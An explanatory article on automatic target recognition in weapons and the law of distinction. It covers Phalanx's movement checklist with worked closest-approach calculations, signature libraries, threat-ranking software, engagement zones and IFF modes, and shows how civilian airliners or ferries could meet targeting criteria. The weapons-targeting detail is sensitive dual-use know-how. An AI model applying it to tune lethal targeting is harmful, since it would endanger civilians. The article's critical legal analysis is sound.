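# Checklist-Based Automatic Target Recognition and the Problem of Telling Civilian from Military Objects

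## What target recognition does and what the law requires it to distinguish

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns a sensor contact to a target type without a person classifying it. A contact, or track, is an unidentified object that a sensor has detected and is following. Suppose a warship's radar detects a fast contact closing on the ship. It could be an anti-ship missile or an airliner on a scheduled route, and the ship's computer has to label it from a few measurements in time for the ship to defend itself.

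*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), dates automatic target recognition software to the 1970s and finds that it has relied on pattern recognition ever since. The survey counted at least 154 military systems that used autonomy for some part of targeting. All such software works from physical measurements, but the law of war protects objects for what they are and how people use them, which cannot always be determined from those measurements.

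### From detection to firing

The software first detects an object by picking it out from a background of waves, ground or weather, then tracks it to determine its speed and course. Next it classifies the object broadly, for example as an aircraft, missile or ship, and then identifies the particular type and, where possible, the side it belongs to. To identify an object, the software usually compares its signature (the measurable pattern it gives off or reflects, such as sound, heat or a radar echo) with a target library of stored signatures. The weapon fires only after a further decision to treat the object as a target and to use that particular weapon on it.

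*Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), the report of a study panel of the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, describes targeting as "strictly a human decision process", and its chart of the attack sequence gives ATR no direct role in that decision. The software comes back into use afterwards, to find the chosen object again and guide the weapon onto it. By then the search area is so small that false alarms are unlikely.

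This account does not fit a ship under missile attack well. A close-in weapon system, a short-range automatic gun or missile launcher that defends a ship or base against incoming missiles, may have to fire before a person can react. In automatic mode, it fires on anything that meets its criteria. People still make a targeting decision, but they make it earlier and in general terms, when they set the criteria and switch the weapon on.

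The question of whether an object is civilian arises at two points in the sequence. During identification, the software may assign the contact to the wrong class (misidentification), for instance by labelling an airliner as a fighter. At the targeting decision, the label may be correct but the attack still unlawful because that particular object is serving civilians. ATR does little to answer the question at either point. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, existing systems can separate military from civilian objects only very crudely, by ignoring everything that does not match a stored target.

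Algorithms also have difficulty ignoring objects that are not targets. Dougherty reports results for algorithms that processed high-resolution radar images of 12 types of military target and 15 other vehicles. When set to find 90% of the targets, the algorithms named the type correctly 85% of the time. They also labelled half of the non-targets as targets, and 90% of the non-targets that were about the size of a target. The panel noted that such vehicles could belong to allies, industry or civilians. When set to find 50% of the targets, the algorithms mislabelled 10% of the non-targets.

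These figures are two decades old and don't indicate the error rates of current software, but the trade-off behind them is general. Dougherty explains it with a made-up task of picking out the boys in a group of children by height alone. A cut-off of six feet three inches finds 5% of the boys and no girls, while a cut-off low enough to find 99% of the boys also includes 90% of the girls. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and a developer who reports only how many targets a system finds leaves out how often it mistakes other objects for targets.

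### Written rules and learned classifiers

Engineers can give the software its criteria in two ways. The older is the checklist rule, a written test on measured features, such as a speed range, that a contact must pass to count as a target. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing weapons used simple criteria: shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions or both for missiles, and sound for submarines. A person can read such a rule and, after an accident, work out which tests the contact passed. But the rule covers only what its writers thought of, and a civilian object passes if its measurements fall within the limits. The categories can also be very coarse. Robotic sentry guns could recognise a human but could not tell a soldier from a civilian, although one retired model, Samsung's SGR-A1, could detect arms raised in surrender. Stored signatures also become outdated. Dougherty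 mentions a programme whose expensively collected signature library worked less well after the sensor was changed between development and production.

A learned classifier gets its criteria from labelled examples through machine learning, and no person writes them. Developers give the program many pictures of, say, tanks and trucks, and training adjusts it until its labels mostly agree with theirs. The program can pick up differences that nobody could write down as a rule, such as those between a tank and a school bus, an example Boulanin and Verbruggen give. They describe two drawbacks. Suitable training data is scarce, with much of it classified, and developers can observe the program's inputs and outputs but have trouble following the steps between. This opacity matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in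 use, because nobody can be sure beforehand how the classifier will react. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found learned classifiers for target recognition only in experimental research, but that finding is now out of date.

Replacing a checklist with a learned classifier changes how the software distinguishes between types of object. It still takes in the same sensor readings and outputs a type of object.

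### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify them by the role a person plays in an attack, using terms that Human Rights Watch introduced in 2012. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody is involved in the attack once the weapon is active.

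Of the 154 systems in the SIPRI survey, 50 used ATR to help a person decide whether to attack. Another 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Most of those protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, generally under human supervision. For a further 31, mainly air defences, Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish from open sources whether a person had to approve the shot. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, all but one known to be unarmed.

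The word "autonomous" covers more than one of these roles. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this definition as the standard one. It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, missiles that home on radar emissions, and even landmines, which need no computer. In 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal systems, but added that the weapon must be capable of engaging in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood also find this too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. Negotiators have not yet turned any of this into a treaty. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to two more years of work, according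 to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

None of the three roles implies anything about what the person knows. An operator who must approve each shot is in the loop even if the software's label is the only information they have about the target.

### The duty of distinction

The central legal text is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

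The definition that matters most for ATR is in Article 52, which defines a military objective as an object that meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Nature is what the object is in itself; a tank, for example, is military by nature. Location concerns the ground it occupies, as with a bridge on a supply route. Use is what people are doing with it now, and purpose is what they intend to do with it later. *Military objectives*, a page by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre on cyber defence, describes the assessment as case by case. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* likewise describes it as an ad hoc decision by commanders.

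Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objective is military, and an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the objective is not. People bear the duty to verify, whatever software they use, and the duty to stop has practical effect only while a person or system can still call off the weapon.

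By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey had never signed. But CCDCOE treats the definition of a military objective as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

These articles also apply only partly to the warship and the airliner. Under Article 49, this part of the Protocol covers warfare that may affect civilians on land and otherwise leaves the law of sea and air warfare unchanged. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", in conformity with that law, to avoid losses of civilian lives. A crew that fires in self-defence is still carrying out an "attack", because Article 49's definition includes violence in defence.

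Article 52 and automatic target recognition (ATR) both identify civilian objects by exclusion. Sassòli and Cameron (2006) observe that civilian objects cannot be positively defined in law; they are whatever is not a military objective. ATR software excludes objects that don't resemble a stored target, while the legal test is whether an object contributes to the fighting. Because these criteria differ, there is no reason to expect them to classify the same objects as civilian.

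The rule on doubt is also hard to translate into software. It protects objects *normally dedicated* to civilian purposes, such as churches and schools, so somebody must already know roughly what an object is before the presumption can apply. An unidentified blip on a radar screen does not clearly fall into that category. The main protection for the people aboard is the duty to take precautions. The cut-off between target and non-target bears directly on that duty, because a setting that finds nearly every target will also resolve many doubtful cases against civilians.

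### What a sensor does not measure

A truck on a road behind the front is a military objective by its use if it carries shells to a gun battery, but a civilian object if it carries grain to a town. Trucks doing either job can have the same shape, speed, heat and radar echo, and a classifier that labels both "truck" is correct. Even identifying the cargo might not settle the legal question, which can depend on where the grain is going, because Article 54's special protection for civilian food supplies does not cover food that feeds only the enemy's soldiers.

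The second example is a school that has moved into a former barracks. From above, the site still has long blocks, a parade ground and a perimeter wall, and an old target list may still include it as a military site. Its present use is civilian, and Article 52 names schools among the objects to be presumed civilian in case of doubt. The reverse happens when soldiers turn a working school into a base that still looks like a school.

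Two of the four legal tests, purpose and use, concern things that a sensor does not measure. The nature test suits ATR best. The location test suits it only partly. An instrument can easily fix a position, but whether holding that position or denying it to the enemy helps an army depends on the campaign.

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2021) adopts Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge has to "track" the facts. A soldier knows that a person is a civilian only if the soldier would believe it when it is true and would stop believing it if it were false. In Devitt's example, a soldier in a tank holds fire because a data feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians are there. The soldier's belief is true, and reasonable given how reliable the feed has been, but it is not knowledge,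 because the soldier would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. The label "truck" fails in the same way as evidence about the cargo, because it would be the same whether the truck carried grain or shells.

Machines can sometimes gather evidence of use. A drone that watches a depot for hours may record soldiers loading the shells, whereas even a person could not see the truck's cargo in a single image. Devitt leaves open that software may come to reason through many aspects of distinction faster and more fully than people do, and might call off a strike when a child walks into the building. How well a system can judge use depends on the range of information and the time it has, and a ship's defences against a missile have little of either. The airliner case is mostly a problem of recognising an object's nature, which better sensors and matching can reduce, but even perfect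 recognition of type would not settle the legal question for the truck and the school.

### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how often civilian objects are mistaken for military ones. Engineering descriptions give the criteria a weapon applies, which show what civilian objects could meet them but seldom how many do. Experiments on operators can isolate a single cause, such as wrong advice from a machine, because the researchers hold the rest constant, but the volunteers know that nobody will die. Investigations of mistaken shootdowns cover decisions made with lives at stake, often in detail, but these few cases give no error rate because nobody investigated the many contacts that crews judged correctly. Tests of learned classifiers do give an error rate, but only for the images in the test. Battlefield records are the most direct evidence and the least complete. Armed forces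 hold most of the data, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack. Legal analysis can separate lawful mistakes from unlawful ones once the other sources have supplied the facts.

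## How a checklist classifies a target by movement and signature

The simplest checklists use movement. A radar can measure any contact's position, speed and course within seconds. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that air-defence systems generally identify incoming threats by trajectory and velocity alone. Other weapons compare a contact's radio emissions, sound, magnetism or shape with stored examples. Published descriptions explain both methods in general terms but omit most of the exact thresholds.

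### The Phalanx tests

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy warships, became the most widely deployed close-in weapon system, according to Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), an article for the navy. The U.S. Navy's 2021 fact file, *MK 15*, lists high-speed aircraft and anti-ship missiles among the gun's targets, so the checklist cannot rule out an airliner just because it is an aircraft.

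Boulanin and Verbruggen describe three tests. The software checks whether the contact is approaching the defended point, whether its predicted path will hit that point, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at contacts within a speed range that excludes very slow and very fast objects. An operator can adjust the limits by hand.

Their source, a 2009 article by R. Stoner on the website NavWeaps, describes a different path test, in which the software uses the contact's heading and speed to work out whether it *could manoeuvre* to hit the ship. An aircraft that will miss on its present course may pass this version of the test, though it fails the other. Stoner also writes that Phalanx does not recognise replies from a friend-or-foe transponder, so a reply cannot take a contact off the list.

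### Closest point of approach

To predict whether a contact will hit, the software needs its closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance it will reach from the defended point if it keeps its course and speed. Let **r** be the contact's position relative to the ship, and **v** its velocity relative to the ship (its own velocity minus the ship's). After t seconds its relative position is **r** + **v**t, and the square of its distance is

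|**r** + **v**t|² = **r**·**r** + 2t(**r**·**v**) + t²(**v**·**v**).

The dot stands for the scalar product: multiply the matching components of two vectors and add the results. The distance is smallest where the slope of this expression is zero, that is, where 2(**r**·**v**) + 2t(**v**·**v**) = 0. Solving for t gives

t = −(**r**·**v**)/(**v**·**v**),

and putting that time back into |**r** + **v**t| gives the distance. The sign of **r**·**v** also answers the approach test. It is negative while the contact is closing and positive once it is moving away.

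A hypothetical airliner is flying at 230 m/s past a stationary ship. It starts 40 km from the ship along its course and 3 km to the side. In kilometres and seconds, **r** = (40, 3) and **v** = (−0.23, 0), so **r**·**v** = −9.2 and **v**·**v** = 0.0529, which makes t about 174 seconds. At that time the airliner is level with the ship and 3 km away.

Now suppose the airliner turns 5 degrees towards the ship, as a pilot might to follow a route or avoid a storm. The time stays at about 174 seconds, but the distance falls to about 0.5 km. A turn of 4.3 degrees would take it directly overhead.

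These figures ignore height. At a cruising height of 10 km, the airliner never comes within 10 km of the ship on either course, so a calculation that included height would separate it much better from a low-flying missile. Neither description of Phalanx lists height as a separate test.

The prediction also depends on how accurately the radar measures the course. An error of one degree moves the predicted pass by about 0.7 km when the airliner is 40 km away, but by less than 0.2 km when it is 10 km away. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025), a study of collision warnings between aircraft, found that uncertainty about velocity makes the predicted closest approach less certain at longer distances. A crew can wait for a better prediction, but an aircraft flying at 230 m/s is 43 seconds away at 10 km.

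No term in the formula measures hostility. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) uses the same quantities, recalculated with each new sensor reading, to keep a delivery drone clear of crewed aircraft.

### Which tests the airliner passes

In the following table, every "yes" counts towards an attack.

| Test | Original course | After a 5-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Is it approaching? | Yes, for 174 seconds | Yes, for 174 seconds |
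| Is its speed within the limits? | Yes, if the limits admit subsonic missiles | Yes, on the same condition |
| Will it hit on its predicted path? | No, it passes at 3 km | Only if the software allows a margin of 0.5 km |
| Could it manoeuvre to hit? | Yes | Yes |

Speed does little to distinguish the airliner from a cruise missile. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) uses a cruise missile flying at 280 m/s as a generic example, and the airliner is less than a fifth slower. A speed range wide enough to cover different subsonic missiles would probably cover airliners too.

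The path is the only remaining test that could rule out the airliner as a target. If the software uses only the contact's current heading, the predicted miss of 3 km rules the airliner out, but a small turn would remove most of that protection. If the software uses where the contact could go, none of the tests rules out the airliner at 40 km.

The result of the manoeuvre test then depends on the turning radius the software uses for the contact. At this speed, an airliner banking at 25 degrees has a turning radius of about 11.6 km. Once it is within about 8 km of the ship, measured along its course, it can no longer turn tightly enough to hit the ship, so it would pass the test for the first 140 seconds and fail it for the last 34. But the software has not identified the contact as an airliner. If it uses the radius of a missile turning at 10 g, which is only about 0.5 km at this speed, the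 airliner passes the test for the whole approach.

In that case, factors outside the checklist protect the airliner. The gun's range is too short to reach an aircraft at cruising altitude, whatever the test results. The crew can also keep the weapon out of automatic mode, or planners can prohibit firing into part of the sky.

A weapon can fire on an object that should fail its checklist. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips meant to confuse an incoming missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett* targeted the cloud, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, injuring no one. A drifting cloud should not pass a test for missile speed, and NavWeaps describes the incident as a malfunction. Knowing a weapon's written rules is therefore not enough to fully predict what it will do, because its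 radar and software may apply them incorrectly.

### Matching a signature to a library

A signature test depends on information about types of object, but a movement test does not. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the target library in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) as a set of approved targets, and a weapon does not attack a contact that matches none of them. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the software cannot learn new signatures once the weapon is in use.

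Distance, viewing angle and weather all change a sensor reading, so no reading matches a stored signature exactly. Designers have to allow some tolerance around each signature, and any civilian object whose reading falls within it counts as a match. A library of approved targets also has no entries for civilian objects, so the software cannot detect that a contact looks more like a ferry than a frigate.

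Some designers combine movement and signature tests. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examines uncrewed attack boats disguised as another class of vessel, and checks whether a boat moves as its apparent class normally would. A boat that looks recreational but approaches a ship unusually fast is flagged. This check can help detect disguised attack boats, but it would also flag a real pleasure boat approaching at the same speed.

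### Radio emissions

A radar's transmissions reveal its position, which makes it a suitable target for a weapon that searches without a human operator. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on targets it finds. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it flies to an area its operators have chosen, switches on a seeker that detects radar signals, and attacks without further approval. The upgraded Harpy NG can work through several pre-programmed scenarios and moves on to secondary targets if it cannot find the primary ones.

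Most loitering munitions are remotely operated. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four in service that could find, track and attack a target by themselves. All four were Israeli, and those with a choice of modes seemed to use the autonomous one only against air defences. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a report for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, describes the later Mini Harpy as having a human operator who approves the strike by video, though the manufacturer also mentions a fully autonomous option.

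An entry for a radar might record its frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. An airport's air-traffic radar also sweeps the sky for aircraft and may use the same frequency band as a military surveillance radar. Precise entries could distinguish many military radars from civilian ones by their pulse patterns. But a military radar can vary its pulses to avoid recognition, and entries broad enough to cover those variations will also match more civilian radars.

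Even a perfect signature match doesn't establish whether a target is civilian or military. If an air force starts to use an airport's radar to direct its fighters, the radar may become a military objective without any change in its signal.

### Sound and magnetism

The first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous target-seeking was the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo, which Work says was first used in combat in May 1943. Aircraft dropped it near German submarines, and it used underwater microphones around its middle to locate a submarine and home in on it. A merchant ship's propeller and engines also make noise underwater, so a simple seeker that steers towards noise cannot distinguish the aircrew's intended target from other vessels.

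Later designs were more selective. The American CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the deep ocean floor. Its sonar filtered out surface ships and was set to detect only the acoustic signature of a submarine. When it found a match, it released the torpedo without human involvement. The closest civilian equivalent to a naval submarine would be a research submersible, which is rare and usually much smaller and quieter.

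Other naval mines use a sensor that detects how a passing steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. A ferry or cargo ship disturbs the field too, sometimes more than a frigate does, because navies treat their ships to reduce their magnetism and commercial owners generally don't. A mine that also requires a particular sound is harder to set off by mistake, but a merchant ship with engines like a warship's could still meet both conditions.

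### Shape, height and radar profile

Weapons that search for vehicles on land must pick them out of a much more varied background. Britain's Brimstone missile can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that its high-resolution radar can identify buses, cars and buildings as invalid targets. The Australian Drone 40, which soldiers fire from a grenade launcher, can distinguish the radar profile of certain targets, such as a T-72 tank. Kayser quotes its manufacturer's chief executive as promising that the drone will never attack without human confirmation.

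Buses and cars are fairly easy to reject because they differ from tanks in outline and structure. A tracked bulldozer is harder to reject because its bulk, steel surfaces and running gear are much like those of an armoured vehicle. A missile that correctly rejects buses might still mistake a bulldozer for a tank, particularly if a wall partly hides the bulldozer. A 2011 review that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite found that target recognition software performed reliably in good weather against an uncluttered background, but false detections rose significantly when either condition worsened.

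The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile recognises ships by their shape and heat. Operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models for its library, and the missile uses an infrared camera to detect features that identify a ship's class. Its manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the chance of an inadvertent attack on a civilian ship at close to zero. This is the company's own estimate, though it is plausible for a warship with a distinctive mast and gun. It is less reassuring for a commercial ferry, because if a navy has hired one ferry to carry troops and added its class to the library, a sister ship carrying tourists has the same silhouette.

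### Ranking contacts by capability and intent

A defended site may face more contacts than it can engage at once, so threat-evaluation software ranks them. Roux and van Vuuren (2007) report in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* that the software typically judges each contact's capability and intent. Capability is the power to do harm, which depends on the contact's weapons, its distance and how many others accompany it. Intent is the will to do harm, which the software must infer from signs such as speed, heading, height, emissions from a weapon-aiming radar and attempts to avoid detection. Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, sorts the inputs of a naval model in a similar way but treats proximity as a separate category.

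Roux and van Vuuren consider capability fairly straightforward to assess but intent often very subjective. Many signs of intent are also ordinary in civil flight. An airliner landing beside a naval base descends, keeps a steady heading towards the base and gets closer to it. In their review, the contacts to be evaluated include aircraft that another system has labelled "unknown" or hostile, so the airliner enters the ranking if that system fails to identify it.

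Some programs check for more specific manoeuvres. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) derives three rules from fighter tactics: the other aircraft is getting closer, is pointing at one's own aircraft, and is behind it. The program calculates the fraction of a short period during which each rule holds, so a momentary alignment counts for less. But an airliner following another aircraft along the same route could satisfy all three rules for several minutes.

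In *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, Roux and van Vuuren (2008) describe a design whose simplest part flags suspicious behaviour for an operator, such as a sudden change of speed or a departure from an approved air lane. They list a wrong reply to a friend-or-foe challenge and the emission of smoke or vapour among the possible grounds for classing an aircraft as unknown or hostile. An airliner with an engine on fire also emits smoke, and it may well leave its lane to reach the nearest runway.

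A more elaborate part of the design gives each aircraft a threat value between 0 and 1 for every defended site. One method again uses the scalar product, here of the aircraft's direction of travel and the direction from the aircraft to the site. A result of 1 means the aircraft is flying straight at the site. The invented airliner's score barely changes, from 0.997 on its original course to 0.9999 after the turn, although the turn reduces its predicted pass distance from 3 km to 0.5 km. A score based on that distance would separate the two cases far better.

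The program then multiplies each value by the importance of the site and adds the results. Suppose an airfield has a weight of 0.7 and a bridge 0.3. An aircraft that scores 0.2 for the airfield and 0.9 for the bridge gets 0.41 overall, while one that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.5 and ranks higher. Roux and van Vuuren want operators to be able to override these values. They also leave transport aircraft out of the model, reasoning that they pose no direct threat. That is reasonable for a known transport, but if an airliner is entered as "unknown", the model will evaluate it by methods meant for fighters and bombers.

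Other designers write down expert opinion as rules. The rules in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) classify a contact as a high threat if it is close, fast, low and very lethal, with a high angle of attack and the intent to strike, and as a low threat if it is distant, slow and high-flying on a surveillance mission. The designers wrote a minimal set of rules and had the program fill in the cases in between, with the rules numbered up to 1,215. A person can read any one of these rules but would struggle to keep the whole set in mind.

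The same program has a setting called the conflict level, from 0 for peace to 1 for full-scale war, which changes how it interprets intent. Users set the level based on their own assessment of the situation. The same aircraft track can therefore look more hostile when the crew expects an attack.

Sahni and Das (2026), in *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process*, base their program on rules from intuition and expert judgement, which they then adjusted in simulations. In one of their results, the program treats a very close cargo aircraft that intends to attack as a much greater threat than a distant fighter. The ordering is sensible given that intent, but the scenario supplied it. In a real case somebody would have to infer the intent, and an innocent cargo aircraft at the same distance produces the same range, speed and height readings.

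Their worked example also shows how weighting can override sensible rules. The rules rate a close, fast fighter on a strike mission as a high threat and a slow, high-flying "other" aircraft as a low one. Yet the final list ranks "other" sixth out of nine and the fighter eighth, because intent carries less than 1% of the total weight and the angle of attack carries 38%. An unrecognised civil aircraft would fit only in the list's "other" category.

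The simpler method is to deal with the closest threat first. Starý and colleagues describe this as typical of older air-defence systems, which calculate time to impact as distance divided by speed. The formula assumes that every contact is flying straight at the defended site. The invented airliner therefore has a calculated time to impact of 174 seconds and ranks ahead of a missile 60 km away at 280 m/s, which has 214 seconds.

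Starý and colleagues found that a method weighing several criteria achieved 10.7% more expected kills than engaging the closest threat first in one set of simulated attacks. All 20 contacts in each simulation were hostile, as were the aircraft and missiles in Sahni and Das's scenario, so neither trial could show whether the program would rank a civilian aircraft near the top of its list. A ranking always has a first entry, even when every contact is harmless, so somebody must also decide what score is high enough to justify an attack.

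### Engagement zones and civil flight paths

Planners can supply some of the missing information in advance by setting an engagement zone, which is the space, and often the period, in which a weapon may fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that crews generally update air-defence systems during operations with the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, which the systems use to calculate where an attack is safe. For missiles that search an area on the ground or at sea, the operator has to judge beforehand whether civilians might be there.

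A zone tests position and time, both of which sensors measure well. Unlike the Phalanx tests, it draws on knowledge about civilians, because planners set its boundaries knowing that airliners use that part of the sky. The software still does not identify the contact as an airliner.

A protected lane with poorly chosen boundaries could stop a ship from defending itself. Suppose the lane extends 5 km to either side of the hypothetical airliner's original course. After its 5-degree turn, the airliner is 3.5 km from the centre line when it draws level with the ship, so it is still inside the lane. But the ship, 3 km from the centre line, is inside too. If the lane reached down to the sea, the ship could not fire at a missile coming along it. Planners might instead protect only the airspace above a certain height, since airliners cruise high and many anti-ship missiles fly low.

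An enemy who knows the lanes can use them for cover. Flight plans also go out of date when an airliner leaves late or diverts around a storm. An aircraft that strays from its lane loses the protection of the zone just as software like Roux and van Vuuren's flags it as suspicious. Crews therefore need current information from civil air-traffic controllers as well as a good map.

### Why a match does not settle civilian status

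Boulanin and Verbruggen judge that such systems apply distinction only crudely, by ignoring whatever does not match, and this is accurate for weapons with a library of approved targets. The people compiling the library do not have to consider civilian objects, so a civilian object's protection depends on how little it resembles a target. A missile that looks for frigates will ignore a rowing boat, but whether it ignores a ferry about as long as a frigate depends on the quality of the images and the tolerance around each library entry.

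Movement checklists are even cruder because they don't include what a target looks like. Phalanx classifies anything that approaches on a threatening path at a suitable speed as a missile. This helps against missiles that aren't in any library, but it also means that an aircraft can match the checklist by turning, as friendly aircraft did in 2003 when US Patriot batteries classified them as missiles.

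The verdict is a little harsh on systems in use. If Brimstone recognises buses and cars as invalid targets, it does more than ignore unfamiliar shapes. A zone drawn around civil flight paths also protects airliners that would otherwise meet every criterion for a target. In both cases, the improvement came from people adding information about civilians to the system.

Better sensors can reduce errors caused by coarse readings. If a bulldozer and a tank give the same reading on a coarse radar, any rule that uses only that reading must give them the same label, but a finer image may show the difference. A finer image will not help with the airport radar or the hired ferry, because their use can change while their readings stay the same. A learned classifier that receives only those readings would not help either, nor would a longer checklist unless one of its tests measured something that had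 changed.

Physical features are still evidence of an object's status, and very good evidence for a tank, since few civilians drive one. But the law requires an attacker to consider more than status. The rule of proportionality also prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that existing systems cannot detect whether civilians surround a target. A system could therefore identify a tank correctly without detecting a family sheltering beside it.

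### Where a checklist works well

With a short written list, engineers can state beforehand what the weapon should do with a given speed and course, and check afterwards whether it did. NavWeaps reports that a prototype Phalanx shot down every missile that testers fired at a retired destroyer, and that in 1977 trials it picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. Those trials measured how well the gun finds missiles. To measure the risk to airliners, a navy could run recorded civil flights through the same software and count how many meet every criterion on the list.

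Work argues that eight decades of use have proved such weapons effective, reliable and safe when people activate them for a suitable purpose. He also cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan, which found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible, and that human operators made most of the errors. This is a fair warning against assuming that people identify targets better than checklists do, but it doesn't establish that checklists are better. People also made most of the identifications, and the figures include no error rate for either.

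The case for classifying targets by signature is strongest where there are no civilians. Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack by CAPTOR as extremely low because it operated in waters with no civilian objects, its sonar ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The acoustic signature was only one of these safeguards. A mine that reacted to any steel hull in a shallow strait full of ferries and fishing boats would have lacked all three.

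Kayser, on the other side of the debate, similarly notes that designers first applied autonomous targeting mainly at sea and in the air, where there are fewer objects and the background is more uniform. Landmines were the exception, and they caused serious humanitarian problems. The checklist for a pressure-activated anti-vehicle mine has only one item, a minimum weight, which a loaded farm tractor also meets.

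The land version of Phalanx, called Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also fire at surface craft. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong object on land. Rockets and mortar shells have few civilian lookalikes, so the narrower target list greatly reduces the chance of error, at some loss of military usefulness.

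The US military went further with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition designed to fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its library. It could have searched a larger area if the targets were closer. It passed its tests, but according to Work, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. Their concern is supported by the way the risk of a false match grows with each civilian vehicle the munition encounters. If one civilian vehicle in 100 produces a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% after 10 vehicles and about 87% after 200.

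## How identification friend or foe works and whom it protects

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio question-and-answer system by which an aircraft or ship shows that it is friendly. Movement and signature tests rely on outside observation, and IFF is the only input through which a contact reports its own identity, so people often call it the main safeguard against mistaken attacks. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), the alliance's guidance on how military and civil users share the sky, treats electronic interrogation as the primary means of identification but warns operators not to rely on it alone. IFF is much more of a safeguard for friendly military aircraft than for airliners.

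### From question to screen

*Identification Equipment*, a chapter of an older US Navy training manual, describes the exchange between a warship and an aircraft. An interrogator on the ship transmits pulses at 1,030 MHz through a rotating antenna, usually mounted on the search radar's antenna. The pattern of the pulses specifies what information the aircraft should return. The aircraft's transponder receives them and transmits a coded reply at 1,090 MHz in all directions. The ship determines the aircraft's bearing from the direction of the antenna, and its distance from the delay before the reply arrives. For an airliner 40 km away, the signals take about 0.27 milliseconds to travel there and back.

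The interrogator transmits slightly before the radar pulse, so the reply appears next to the radar echo on the operator's screen. A symbol shows that the contact has replied, and the operator can read the code of an aircraft within a selected area of the screen. Only position links the reply to the echo, so if the contact leaves the selected area and another aircraft enters it, the operator may read the wrong aircraft's code.

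Replies to most of the older questions look alike, so the interrogator has to keep track of which question it sent to tell an identity code from an altitude. Separate circuits discard replies meant for other ships. They also stop aircraft from answering the weaker signals that leak from the sides of the antenna, because those answers would make one nearby aircraft appear in several directions at once.

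Civil air traffic control works on the same principle. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Surveillance Systems* (2015) shows a controller's screen on which each tracked aircraft is labelled with its identity, altitude and ground speed. The label flashes if the pilot selects an emergency code. The controller's computer can name the flight because it holds the flight plan and assigned the code. A warship's crew without access to those records would learn only that something replied with a code such as 2102.

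### Which questions an airliner answers

Engineers call each type of question a mode. Military modes have numbers and civil modes have letters. One mode has both because military and civil users share it.

| Mode | Users | What the reply contains | Does an airliner answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | A two-digit code, usually for the mission | No |
| 2 | Military | A four-digit code for a particular aircraft or ship | No |
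| 3/A | Military and civil | A four-digit code from air traffic control | Yes |
| C | Military and civil | Altitude, in steps of 100 feet | Yes |
| S | Mainly civil | An address unique to the aircraft, with altitude and other data | Yes, if suitably equipped |
| 4 | Military | An encrypted sign of friendly status | No |
| 5 | Military | An encrypted sign of friendly status, with further data | No |

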